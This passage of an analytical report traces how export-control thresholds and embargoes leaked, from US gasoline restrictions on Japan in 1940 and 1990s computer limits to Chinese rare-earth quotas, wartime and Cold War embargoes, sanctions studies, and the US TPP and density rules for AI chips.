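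Licences overstate deliveries, however. Only about 4 million of the 9.2 million barrels had left the country when Yost wrote, along with about a quarter of the 22 million barrels of crude oil that the department had licensed. Even so, trade had grown quickly. According to Hansard (1941), the British minister Hugh Dalton told Parliament that the United States had sent Japan about 13,000 tons (roughly 110,000 barrels) of motor and aviation fuel in August 1940, compared with 2,500 tons a year earlier. In one week of September, Treasury officials counted 159,229 barrels of high-grade gasoline.

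The scrap restriction leaked more simply, because officials approved the licences. Morgenthau's papers show shipments of No. 1 scrap to Japan rising from 450 tons in the week ending 10 August to 12,168 tons three weeks later. In late September the government announced that it would stop exports of all grades, but only from mid-October. The British feared that Japan would buy heavily in the last fortnight, directly or through Latin America. They pointed to 150,000 tons of scrap on sale in Mexico at $17 a ton. Bethlehem Steel might have bought it to keep it off the market, but the price was $2 more than the company expected to pay once the ban took effect. By November scrap could go only to the Western Hemisphere and the British Empire, as a minister explained in Hansard (1940).

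American officials understood the gasoline problem within weeks. In September they extended the licence requirement to equipment and plans for making aviation fuel and tetraethyl lead, according to a White House press release (1940). Roosevelt talked in cabinet of lowering the threshold from 87 octane to 85. The navy secretary, Frank Knox, suggested the level of ordinary car fuel, and by the account given at Morgenthau's meeting everyone approved except the secretary of state, Cordell Hull. Morgenthau held the *Panamanian* on the president's orders, but his lawyer warned him that he could not do so indefinitely without a change in the rules, and the threshold stayed at 87.

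The State Department defined aviation gasoline narrowly because it feared war. Its 1943 account, *Relations With Japan 1938-1940*, says that officials, including the military chiefs, thought embargoes on strategic goods risked Japanese retaliation for which the United States was unprepared. In September 1940 the ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew, warned that Japan might answer an oil embargo with a sudden military strike. The same account states that the department refused licences for aviation gasoline from August 1940. That was accurate under the department's own definition, which excluded millions of barrels of gasoline just below its threshold.

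Yost proposed a new threshold of about 65 octane without lead and 80 with it. He also wanted to limit exports of gasoline below the threshold to their 1935–1939 average. This limit mattered as much as the new threshold because it would leave a buyer little to gain by shifting to a lower grade. He suggested waiting until Japan's foreign minister had returned home from Europe and an oil contract in the Netherlands Indies had been renewed.

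Roosevelt adopted rules much like these on 1 August 1941, but they hardly mattered because he had frozen Japanese assets in the United States a week earlier, after Japan moved troops into southern Indochina. Japanese buyers could still apply for oil licences, but American officials did not release the dollars to pay for the oil. The historian Irvine Anderson argued in 1975 that Roosevelt had not intended a complete embargo and that officials below him created one. Edward Miller's *Bankrupting the Enemy* (2007) also treats the freeze as the decisive step.

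By 1941 the restriction had done little to shrink Japan's oil reserves. *Japanese naval oil storage on 27 June 1941* (2024), on the naval history blog Warshipsresearch, reports estimates by the American naval attaché in Tokyo that ranged from 6 million to 10.8 million tons, or between one and two years of consumption at the rate he gave. After the war the US Strategic Bombing Survey put the stock in December 1941 at about 43 million barrels, close to the lower figure. Most of this was crude and fuel oil, which the regulations did not restrict or officials readily licensed, and Japan had been building its reserves since the 1930s. The stockpile therefore reflects the narrowness of the restriction more than evasion, and the gasoline purchases are clearer evidence of avoidance.

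### Computers in the 1990s

From 1991 the United States and its allies rated computers by composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters calculated this figure from the processors' specifications, without testing the machine on real work. In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. For the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, American companies needed a licence to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a military user or above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian one.

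These numbers owed much to *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart that the government had commissioned. The study examined which computers a government could control. Cheap, compact machines that resellers ship by the thousand are harder to track than room-sized supercomputers sold to a few dozen customers, especially if owners can upgrade them without the maker's help. The study concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control and that this level would rise to about 7,000 by 1997.

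One way to evade the threshold was to upgrade a computer after delivery. Manufacturers designed servers with room for extra processors, which were ordinary parts, but a server's rating under the rules covered only the processors installed at the factory. If each processor adds 500 MTOPS, a server with three of them rates 1,500 and needs no licence, while the same server with all twelve slots filled rates 6,000. In a second Stanford study, published in 1998, Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer proposed that officials judge a machine by the performance its owner could easily reach after delivery.

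The other way around the computer threshold was to cluster smaller machines. In 1994 NASA engineers linked sixteen ordinary personal computers through a standard office network and ran them as one machine, called Beowulf. In 1998 Los Alamos scientists spent about $150,000 on a cluster of 70 off-the-shelf computers that made the list of the world's 500 fastest. These clusters did well on problems that divide into nearly independent parts and poorly when the machines had to exchange data constantly. Each computer in a cluster could be far below the threshold, and the rules didn't limit how many a customer could buy.

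Nobody knows how many such clusters foreign weapons laboratories built, because exporters did not have to report sales of machines below the threshold. Some sales above the threshold were illegal. In 1998 a subsidiary of IBM pleaded guilty to selling computers to Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and paid a fine of $8.5 million.

Congress responded in 1997 by requiring companies to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the third tier, and requiring officials to check on the machines after delivery. In 1998 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, criticised the Stanford study for lacking evidence that the machines were uncontrollable, and noted that nobody had properly assessed what the countries of concern would do with them. In December 2000 it called the system ineffective, because it controlled individual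 machines while buyers could link many weaker ones, and because MTOPS was an outdated measure.

Meanwhile, ordinary computers were becoming fast enough to reach the limit. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as a computer that the American government classed as a weapon. The administration raised the limit for the third tier to 28,000 MTOPS in 2000, to 85,000 in January 2001 and to 190,000 a year later. For military users, the limit had risen 95-fold in six years. If processor speeds doubled every eighteen months, they rose 16-fold in that time, so most of the increase reflected servers with more processors and a government catching up with the market.

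In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which counted only high-precision arithmetic. It credited ordinary processors with 30% of their peak speed and the vector processors found in some supercomputers with 90%. This shifted the control from office equipment towards unusual machines, but the rating still covered only what one exporter shipped.

It is harder to judge whether the leaks harmed American security than whether they occurred. American laboratories had designed most of their nuclear warheads on computers slower than 1,000 MTOPS, so a limit of 2,000 could not have kept a similar capability from another state. Faster computers would still have helped with more detailed simulations, and the controls may have made the target countries wait longer and pay more for them.

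### Rare earths, 2010 and 2025

In 2010 China mined about 97% of the world's rare earths. It set annual export quotas, which it defended as a way to conserve resources and limit pollution, and cut the 2010 quota by about 40%, to some 30,000 tons. That September, after a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard ships near disputed islands, traders reported that shipments to Japan had stopped. China denied ordering a halt, and scholars still disagree about whether it did.

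China's rare earth quotas applied to listed raw products, mainly oxides, salts and metals. They left out magnets and other manufactured goods because China wanted that manufacturing done at home. In a 2014 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, Eugene Gholz, a political scientist who had advised the Pentagon on industrial policy during the crisis, described how exporters avoided the quotas by combining rare earths with a little of another metal and shipping the result as an alloy. In May 2011 China began counting iron alloys that contained more than 10% rare earths by weight, which closed that route and created a new threshold at 10%.

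Other exporters smuggled rare earths out of China. According to a 2012 Chinese government white paper, foreign customs offices recorded between 35% and 59% more rare earths arriving from China than Chinese customs recorded leaving between 2006 and 2008, and more than twice as much in 2011. Differences in how the two sides classified the goods may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, because it is so large. The Chinese government also had a motive to publicise smuggling, since it was then defending its controls as a response to a disorderly industry.

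Prices of some rare earths rose more than tenfold by the middle of 2011 and then fell most of the way back. Legal exporters used less than two thirds of that year's quota. Users had found substitutes or cut waste, investors had put money into mines in Australia and the United States, and speculators had sold their stocks. Gholz took the episode as evidence that even a near-monopoly gave China only brief leverage. Leakage helped make the leverage brief, but its effect can't be separated from those of the other changes using the price record. After the United States, the European Union and Japan won a case at the WTO in 2014, China abolished the quotas in January 2015.

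China's next controls began in April 2025, when it started requiring licences for seven rare earths, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The restrictions also covered permanent magnets, and within weeks carmakers in the United States, Europe and Japan reported shortages that threatened to stop production, according to *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. In 2010 buyers could still get the metals inside alloys and finished parts, but the 2025 controls included magnets, the main finished part.

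A Chinese notice of 9 October 2025 went further. In the translation by CSET (2025), foreign companies would need a Chinese permit to export certain foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value. A listed part worth $200 would need a permit if it contained 20 cents' worth of them. Comparable American rules usually start at 25%. A threshold this low leaves almost no room to evade the rule by diluting the metal, but it creates other difficulties. A manufacturer would have to trace the origin of tiny quantities through several suppliers, and the same part could reach the threshold just because the price of dysprosium, a metal used in magnets, had risen. Chinese officials would also depend on declarations by companies outside China.

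Nobody has tested the 0.1% rule in practice. It was due to take effect on 1 December 2025, according to ChemRadar's *China Imposes a Series of Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025), but China suspended it on 7 November. CIRS's *China Temporarily Suspends Export Controls on Key Raw Materials* lists the notice, No. 61, among six that China paused together after Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce. The pause was due to end on 10 November 2026, but the day before, China extended it to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The truce expires on the same date. As of December 2026, the rule remains suspended and China can still revive it. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the 2025 suspensions did not change the licensing rules of April 2025.

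### What the cases share, and how far to trust them

In all three cases, officials tested goods at the border that buyers could cheaply change or combine afterwards. A Japanese refiner could add lead, a laboratory could add processors, and a magnet maker could use an alloy much as it would have used the metal. Officials could therefore learn little from an accurate test about what the buyer would have a month later.

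Officials kept these lines long after they knew about the gaps because their governments had other aims. Hull wanted to avoid war, the Clinton administration wanted American computer companies to keep their foreign customers, and China wanted manufacturers to buy its magnets. These aims also explain much of why officials drew the lines where they did, so the lines were not simply technical mistakes.

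Japan got nearly the same gasoline at close to the ordinary price, while rare-earth users paid many times the old price for about a year and computer users had to assemble an imperfect substitute themselves. Measured by the price premium, the gasoline restriction was by far the weakest.

Writers on export controls return to these cases because the thresholds failed. Restrictions that hold give historians less to describe, so failure may look more common than it is. The same American campaign against Japan included a restriction that held. In 1938 the State Department asked companies to stop selling aircraft to countries that bombed civilians, and *Relations With Japan 1938-1940* reports that exports of aircraft to Japan ceased, although the department was judging its own policy. The request had no legal force, but it may have worked because there were few manufacturers and no product just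 short of an aircraft could replace one.

The histories also don't establish what would have happened without the restrictions. Japan's gasoline purchases rose after July 1940, but Japan was preparing for a larger war and might have bought as much anyway, perhaps at higher octane. Crude oil offers the closest comparison. Yost found that American crude exports to Japan in 1940 were lower than in recent years while gasoline exports soared, and that Japanese buyers were concentrating on the crudes that yielded the most aviation fuel. This pattern is equally consistent with a deliberate shift to products just outside the definition and with an air force that needed more fuel.

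The effects of a stricter limit are just as hard to assess. The nearly complete cut-off of July 1941 closed the gaps, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor a little over four months later. Grew's warning suggests that an oil embargo in 1940 might have brought war sooner, when the United States was less prepared, but the embargo might also have left Japan with less fuel to fight.

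## Historical embargoes and resale through third countries

The gasoline, computer and rare-earth rules leaked because buyers could get around a definition. Embargoes on whole classes of trade also leak, mostly because third countries keep trading with the target. Records of four such embargoes show roughly how much got through and whether the leaks decided the outcome.

### The blockade of Germany, 1914 to 1919

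When war broke out in August 1914, British and French warships closed the English Channel and the waters between Scotland and Norway. According to historian Alan Kramer's *Naval Blockade of Germany*, in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, Germany's 1,500 merchant ships disappeared from the oceans within a week. At first the Allies stopped only contraband, meaning arms and other goods for the enemy's forces. In March 1915 they extended the ban to all German trade.

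German merchants could still buy through Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, which were neutral. In the first year of the war, New York's exports to Germany fell from $90.7 million to $5.8 million, while its exports to the three Scandinavian countries rose by almost as much, from $20 million to $104 million. Some of the extra goods probably replaced what Scandinavians could no longer buy from countries at war, but by mid-1915 the British government knew that its policy was not working.

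The Allies tried to stop suspicious cargoes one at a time. Patrol ships sent neutral vessels into port, and a committee in London decided which goods to release, using ships' manifests and reports from informants in neutral banks, insurers and trading houses. But a Danish importer could always declare that a cargo was for Denmark. In June 1915 the French proposed limiting each neutral country's imports to the pre-war level, and the Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden accepted such rations for essential goods. Officials no longer had to prove where a particular cargo would end up, because a country that imported no more than its usual amount could resell goods to Germany only if its own people did without.

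The rations still let neutral farmers sell their own produce to Germany while their countrymen ate imported food. In the first half of 1916 the Dutch sold Germany about 5 million gold marks' worth of food a day, perhaps 28% of all German imports by value. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told a secret meeting of politicians that Germany would have lost the war in early 1916 without supplies from the neutrals. He was resisting calls for unrestricted submarine warfare, which would have antagonised those countries, so he had a reason to stress their value.

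The British closed much of this gap in the autumn of 1916 by persuading the Dutch to limit their food exports. The United States entered the war in April 1917, and from July it stopped nearly all its trade with the Netherlands. In constant prices, Germany's imports fell from 10.8 billion marks in 1913 to 5.9 billion in 1915, recovered to 6.4 billion in 1916, and fell to 4.2 billion in 1917 and 1918.

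The blockade caused only part of this fall. More than half of Germany's pre-war exports had gone to countries it was at war with by 1917, so it had also lost the income to pay for imports. Between 478,500 and 800,000 German civilians died of illnesses related to hunger, but 1914-1918-online attributes the food shortage more to Germany's own war effort than to the blockade. The army took two thirds of the men who worked on farms, along with many of the horses, and price limits led farmers to hoard food or sell it illegally. German industry replaced some imports. By the end of 1915 it was making 90% of the nitrogen it needed for explosives, which had depended on Chilean saltpetre.

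The army's most serious shortages were of petrol, lubricants and rubber, and these became critical only in 1918. Kramer concludes that the Allies won on the battlefield. According to the Dublin Review of Books, the historian Eric Osborne disagrees and considers the blockade Britain's main contribution to the victory. On either view, trade through the neutrals delayed the blockade's effect by about two years, and the Allies ended that trade by pressing the neutral governments.

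### Arab oil, 1973 to 1974

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel to recover land they had lost in 1967. On 17 October the Arab oil producers, except Iraq, agreed to cut output by 5%, and by another 5% each month until Israel withdrew from the occupied territories. Within days they also stopped shipments to the United States, which was arming Israel, and to the Netherlands. They planned to supply friendly countries in full and neutral countries at a reduced level, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The 1973 oil embargo* (2005).

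Oil is fungible, so the Arab producers cut their total output to keep the embargoed countries from simply buying from other importers, as Licklider (1988) explains in *The Power of Oil*. But the international oil companies controlled where non-Arab oil went, and they sent it to the countries under embargo.

The Anglo-Dutch company Shell trebled its deliveries to the Netherlands from Nigeria and doubled those from Iran, according to the journalist Anthony Sampson. Its directors called the principle "equal misery". Robert Stobaugh, a Harvard professor who later analysed the reallocation, said the companies "lived up to the letter of the embargo, but frustrated the intent", which this report classes as avoidance.

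Hellema, Wiebes and Witte (2004), in *The Netherlands and the Oil Crisis*, used Dutch government archives to reconstruct how much oil reached the Netherlands during the embargo. In February and March 1974 supplies were at 80% to 85% of the previous year's level. Dutch refineries were also processing less, so by March stocks of crude oil were as much as 30% higher than a year earlier. Supplies were back to about normal in April, three months before the embargo formally ended. The historians think the embargo failed mainly because the oil companies decided to spread the shortage across countries. They also think some oil from the embargoing countries may have reached Rotterdam, but the companies refused to open their archives.

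The reallocation moved the shortage from some countries to others. In December 1973, the CIA (1973) estimated each region's oil shortfall for the first quarter of 1974 as a share of its expected consumption.

| Region | Arab plan, no diversion | CIA's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 13% | 13% |
| Western Europe | 18% | 13% |
| Japan | 6% | 19% |
| Other countries | 6% | 7% |

These forecasts relied on little information, and the American figure assumed that the United States would not replace the Arab oil it lost. The shortage was also shorter than the CIA expected, because the Arab producers decided at Christmas to raise their January output by about 11% (CIA, 1974).

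US crude imports fell from about 4.4 million barrels a day in November 1973 to 3.1 million in February 1974, then recovered to 4.0 million in April. But the country produced most of its own oil, and its consumption in 1974 was only 4% lower than in 1973. Darmstadter (2013), in *Recalling the Oil Shock of 40 Years Ago*, calls the embargo largely symbolic and blames the economic damage on the price of oil, which rose from $17 a barrel to $54 in 2012 dollars. He treats the price rise as a separate decision by OPEC, a wider group of oil exporters that included Iran and Venezuela. Licklider also separates the two, but argues that the production cuts and the embargo created the appearance of a worldwide shortage, which helped OPEC charge more. If so, the embargo raised costs for its targets and everyone else, even though it failed to deny the targets oil.

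The producers' stated aim was political. Licklider compared the Middle East policies of the Netherlands, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States from 1967 to 1982, using published material and interviews with officials. None of the five changed its policy much because of the embargo. Japan, which depended most on Middle Eastern oil, made the largest concessions. It called for Israel to leave all the territory taken in 1967 and promised Arab states up to $3.3 billion in aid, though it seems not to have paid much of this. Israel still held most of that territory when the producers lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974.

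Licklider, borrowing from the Swedish scholar Håkan Wiberg, says a sanction must work in three steps: it must keep the goods out, the loss must damage the economy, and the damage must change the government's policy. Leaks directly affect the first step, but they probably weren't the only reason the Arab oil embargo failed, because governments refused the main Arab demands while they still expected a severe shortage. In mid-January 1974 the Dutch cabinet expected supplies to fall to 70% of the previous year's level and rationed petrol, but it still refused to issue the pro-Arab statement that the producers wanted. Licklider found no significant party or leader in any of the five countries who attacked the government for failing to cope with the crisis, though a longer embargo might have changed that.

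### American grain, 1980 to 1981

On 4 January 1980, days after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, President Carter cancelled the sale of 17 million tons of grain to the Soviet Union. He still allowed the 8 million tons a year that the United States had promised under a 1975 agreement. Carter wanted to punish the Soviet Union for the invasion, partly by reducing its supply of meat. The timing seemed good because the Soviet harvest had fallen from 237 million tons in 1978 to 179 million in 1979, and the government needed imported grain to feed livestock.

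Canada, Australia and the European Community agreed not to replace the American grain. Argentina refused and sold the Soviet Union most of its exportable grain, reportedly at prices up to a quarter above normal. Argentina's usual customers then bought more from the United States. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg described this reshuffling in *Lessons of the Grain Embargo* (1980). Before the embargo, American officials had forecast Soviet imports of about 37 million tons for the year to June 1980. The Soviet Union imported about 31 million tons that year and around 34 million the next.

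The shortfall of about 6 million tons was roughly 3% of the grain available in the Soviet Union that year. If other countries had replaced none of the lost grain, the shortfall would have been 17 million tons, or about 8%. Replacement grain from other countries therefore explains why the embargo caused so little hardship, but a complete embargo would probably not have forced the Soviet army out of Afghanistan, where it stayed until 1989.

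Carter also wanted to show that the invasion would have consequences, and the embargo did so. But American farmers resented it, even though their total exports reached a record in 1980. Ronald Reagan promised during his campaign to end the embargo, and he lifted it in April 1981. By then the Soviet Union had signed long-term contracts with other suppliers, so it was less exposed to a future American embargo.

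### CoCom and the propeller machines

Soviet buyers of advanced machinery had few sellers to choose from. In 1949 the United States and its West European allies formed the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, to keep strategic goods from communist countries. Japan joined in 1952. The members met in Paris and agreed on lists of arms, nuclear goods and industrial products to control. Any member could veto another's request for an exception. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and each government enforced the lists through its own laws.

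The standard history is *Economic Containment* (1992), by the political scientist Michael Mastanduno. He distinguishes economic warfare, which tries to weaken the target's whole economy, from a strategic embargo, which covers only goods that would directly help its military. The United States wanted economic warfare in the early 1950s, and its allies agreed during the Korean War. They then insisted on returning to ordinary trade, and CoCom cut its lists sharply in 1954, leaving a narrower embargo that lasted four decades.

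Mastanduno argues that CoCom worked best when the United States made a military case for each item and held its own companies to the rules. In the 1970s the United States wanted better relations with Moscow and requested more exceptions than any other member, which weakened the other members' discipline. In 1982 Reagan tried to go beyond CoCom by banning European companies that used American technology from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan withdrew the ban within months.

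The best-known breach of the embargo was the sale of four milling machines by Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*, agents working for the Soviet government arranged the purchase in 1981. The price was $17.4 million. Each machine was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. Smoother, more precisely shaped propeller blades make less noise, so submarines that use them are harder to detect.

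Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model, which CoCom permitted, to a civilian facility. The Norwegian arms company Kongsberg supplied the computers that controlled the machines. A law firm that Toshiba hired to investigate found that the subsidiary's top managers had authorised the sale, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The machines arrived in 1983 and 1984. The deal became public in 1987, after an employee of a trading company involved in it informed CoCom. A Japanese court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives.

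The military damage is less certain. The Pentagon said that the machines had made Soviet submarines much harder to detect, but the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that American officials contradicted one another about whether the propellers became quieter before or after the sale. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reported the company's claim that the Soviet Union already had similar French equipment. Toshiba had an obvious interest in making this claim, as the Pentagon did in stressing the damage.

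Soviet officials could easily replace American grain by buying from Argentina, but to get machine tools for making propellers they needed two foreign companies willing to break the law. An embargo on a product with few makers can hold for years. But a machine tool lasts for decades and makes other goods, so four of them could supply a whole fleet with propellers, while a few million tons of leaked grain feeds some cattle for a season. AI chips have few makers, like machine tools, but are useful mainly in bulk, like grain.

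### Higher fences around fewer goods

Two panels convened by the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, studied export controls as the Cold War ended. The first, chaired by the former Air Force chief of staff Lew Allen, published *Balancing the National Interest* in 1987. It found that the Soviet Union obtained Western technology by spying, by diverting goods and by buying them legally, and that export controls could do little about the spying. It also estimated that controls had cost the American economy about $9 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. The panel recommended dropping controls on items that buyers could easily get elsewhere and relying less on controls that the United States applied alone. The second panel's report, *Finding Common Ground* (1991), called for further cuts to the control lists after the collapse of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military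 alliance. It also called for more attention to countries seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

People often summarise this position as "higher fences around fewer goods". Suppose an agency can investigate 1,000 exports a year. If 50,000 need a licence, it can investigate 2% of them, and if 5,000 do, it can investigate 20%. A shorter list also costs exporters less and is easier for allies to accept, and Mastanduno's history suggests that allies enforce rules better when they agree with them. The Toshiba case fits the argument too. The machines would have been on even a short list, and the sale succeeded because the Japanese ministry believed the company's paperwork. Japan significantly tightened its enforcement within a year of the scandal, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc*.

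One objection to a short control list is that nobody knows in advance which goods will matter. In 1985 the Pentagon estimated that Western technology was helping about 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year, and much of that technology was ordinary industrial equipment. A short list also leaves more parts and less powerful machines uncontrolled, and buyers can combine these to get around the restrictions. American auditors found this weakness in the limits on computer exports in 2000.

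Shortening a control list is also easier than strengthening enforcement, because exporters welcome a shorter list, while better enforcement costs money and annoys them. CoCom cut its industrial list by about half in 1991 and disbanded in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded it, gives members no veto over one another's exports. The controls therefore covered fewer goods without becoming stronger. This shows a political weakness in the panels' plan, though it doesn't refute them, since governments followed only part of their advice.

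### Studies of many sanctions

The four embargoes are a small sample of famous cases. Economists and political scientists have compiled much larger samples since the 1980s, but most measure whether the target changed its policy, and few measure how many goods got through.

The most widely used collection of sanctions cases is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott of the Institute for International Economics, a Washington research group. The first edition, in 1985, covered 103 cases from 1914 to 1984, and the third, in 2007, covered 204 episodes. The researchers scored each episode from one to four on how far the sender got what it wanted and on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores and counted nine or more as a success. By this measure, 34% of the sanctions succeeded. The rate was about half for modest demands,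 such as the release of a prisoner, but 31% for attempts to weaken the target's military and 21% for attempts to stop a military adventure.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 115 cases in the second edition, which had counted 40 as successes. Pape concluded that military force had decided 18 of the 40, that the target had never conceded in eight, that six were trade disputes rather than sanctions, and that three were impossible to judge. That left five successes, about 4% of all the cases. Elliott replied that Pape gave sanctions credit only when they worked alone, whereas governments usually combine them with threats and diplomacy. The two sides largely agreed about what had happened in most cases but disagreed about how much credit sanctions deserved.

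Neither figure measures how often export restrictions succeed. The collection includes cuts in aid, frozen bank accounts and import bans, which have nothing to do with leakage, and it leaves out most threats that worked without a sanction being imposed. The scoring also suits sanctions that demand a policy change better than those meant to deny a country goods. An embargo can keep a weapon out of a country's hands for ten years without its government ever changing its policy, and a researcher has to guess what the country would otherwise have built.

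Early statistical work on these cases found that sanctions with more international cooperation succeeded less often, although in theory larger coalitions should do better. Using the same collection of cases, Daniel Drezner found in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000) that cooperation reduced the chance of success when governments organised it informally, but improved it when an international organisation supported the sanctions. He attributed the difference to enforcement. Governments join a coalition under pressure, then let their companies resume trade, and the target learns that it only has to wait. An organisation makes it more awkward for members to abandon the sanctions. Governments may also build the largest coalitions for the hardest cases, which would make cooperation look less effective than it is.

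In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), Bryan Early used about sixty years of American sanctions to study the role of third countries. He looked for countries whose trade with the target grew substantially after the United States imposed sanctions, and separated those that traded for profit from those that gave the target aid for political reasons. Sanctions were less likely to succeed when the target had more such trading partners. Many of the countries that traded for profit were American allies. They had large, open economies or good trading links, and they expected Washington to put the alliance ahead of a trade dispute. Dubai, for example, became a major centre for trade with Iran while its government relied on American military protection. Aid was rarer and more expensive for the giver, but it could sustain a target for decades, as Soviet support did for Cuba.

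Total trade is a rough measure of leakage. A neighbour may sell the target more food and cars without passing on any restricted goods, and a few crates of machine parts would hardly show up in the totals. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because third countries may trade more freely with a target once they see that the sanctions are failing. Early's finding about allies is still consistent with the wartime blockade, in which the Allies had to negotiate with friendly neutrals as well as watch the enemy's ports.

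## The US chip thresholds and the products sold just beneath them

BIS publishes its chip thresholds and manufacturers publish their chips' specifications, so outsiders can calculate how far each chip is above or below the thresholds. Nvidia twice designed chips for China that fell just below them. The A800, designed in response to the 2022 rule, had slower links than the original chip but the same processing speed. The H20, designed in response to the 2023 rule, had a much lower processing speed but kept fast links and gained faster memory.

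### How the rules measure a chip

AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding a third, and engineers count each such step as two operations. Chips work faster when the numbers have fewer binary digits (bits), at some cost in precision. BIS (2023) combines speed and precision in a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number)

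The first two terms, multiplied together, give the operations per second that a manufacturer prints on a data sheet. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, the exporter calculates TPP for each length and uses the highest result.

The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It runs at half that speed on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

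Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.45, the figure Rhodium Group gives. BIS counts only the area of processing silicon made with three-dimensional transistors, which manufacturers generally use at 16 nanometres and below. CSET reports that a BIS official clarified that this area includes the small memories built into the processor but excludes the separate memory stacks beside it. A manufacturer therefore can't lower a chip's density by attaching silicon with older, flat transistors or more memory stacks.

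Both measures rely on the highest speed the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, and the rules do not require anyone to measure how fast the chip does real work. Nvidia often quotes speeds for data containing many zeros, which the chip can skip, but BIS counts only the speed without skipping. Nvidia's specifications for the H200, a later version of the H100 with more memory, list 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with skipping. The speed BIS counts is half that, so the H200 has the same TPP as the H100.

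### October 2022: performance and link speed

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set the first version of the threshold. A chip needed a licence for China if its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation came to at least 4,800, and its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The first measure is nearly identical to TPP, and the second counts traffic in both directions but excludes the chip's links to its memory.

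Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for AI data centres, was just above both thresholds. According to Nvidia's *A100 datasheet*, the chip performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 4,992. Its main links run at 600 GB/s, and an ordinary connection to the rest of the computer adds 64 GB/s.

Nvidia cut the speed of the A800's main links to 400 GB/s, according to the chip's data sheet. Lenovo Press, which publishes the computer maker's product guides, describes this as the only difference from the A100 and adds that the A800 was for sale only in China, Hong Kong and Macau. The A800's TPP was still 4,992, but its slower links meant that it did not need a licence. The H800 was a similar adaptation of the H100, whose links run at 900 GB/s according to Nvidia.

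The rule's weakness was that it covered only chips that exceeded both thresholds. A chip with slow enough links could have any amount of processing performance and still go to China without a licence. BIS was relying on slow links to hold back the training of large models, but a year later it concluded that some chips outside the rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Engineering tests are needed to measure how much performance a buyer loses to the slower links, because the data sheets give only the speed of each part.

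### October 2023: performance and density

In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed from the test and added density. It also created two levels of control for data-centre chips:

- **Licence:** a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more. Officials would presumptively refuse applications for China.
- **Advance notice:** a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. An exporter had to notify BIS before shipping to China, and officials had 25 days to object.

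Chips for gaming and other uses outside data centres were exempt below a TPP of 4,800, and above it exporters only had to give advance notice. Rhodium Group pointed out that the density threshold of 5.92 was just below the A100's 6.04. The A800 had the same density and TPP as the A100, so the new rule covered it on both measures.

BIS also gave buyers little time to stock up. According to Rhodium Group, the restrictions on the most powerful chips took effect on 23 October, six days after BIS announced them and more than three weeks ahead of schedule. In the same rule, BIS argued against long notice periods, saying that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers.

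BIS included area in the test to stop customers from buying "a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" instead. If a manufacturer divided the H100's design into four chips with a quarter of the area each, each chip would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold, and together the four would have the same peak performance as one H100. But each chip would still have a density of 19.45, so all four would need a licence under the density test.

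A manufacturer has to use more silicon for the same performance to pass the density test. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs more than 750 square millimetres of advanced silicon to avoid even the notice requirement, nearly as much as a whole H100. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need about 3,000 square millimetres. Advanced silicon is expensive, partly because large chips are more likely to contain a defect. In Rhodium Group's example, 66 chips the size of the A100 fit on one wafer, the disc on which factories make them, and 20 random defects leave about 46 that work.

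CSET offers another explanation for the density test. Officials probably wanted to lower the TPP threshold to 1,600 to catch weaker data-centre chips, but that alone would also have caught discontinued models they had no interest in. Density separates new chips from old ones because newer manufacturing fits more computing power into the same area. According to Rhodium Group, Nvidia's older V100 has a TPP of 2,000 but a density of only 2.45, so the rule doesn't cover it, while Google's newer TPUv4 has a TPP of 4,400 and a density of 7.81 and needs a licence.

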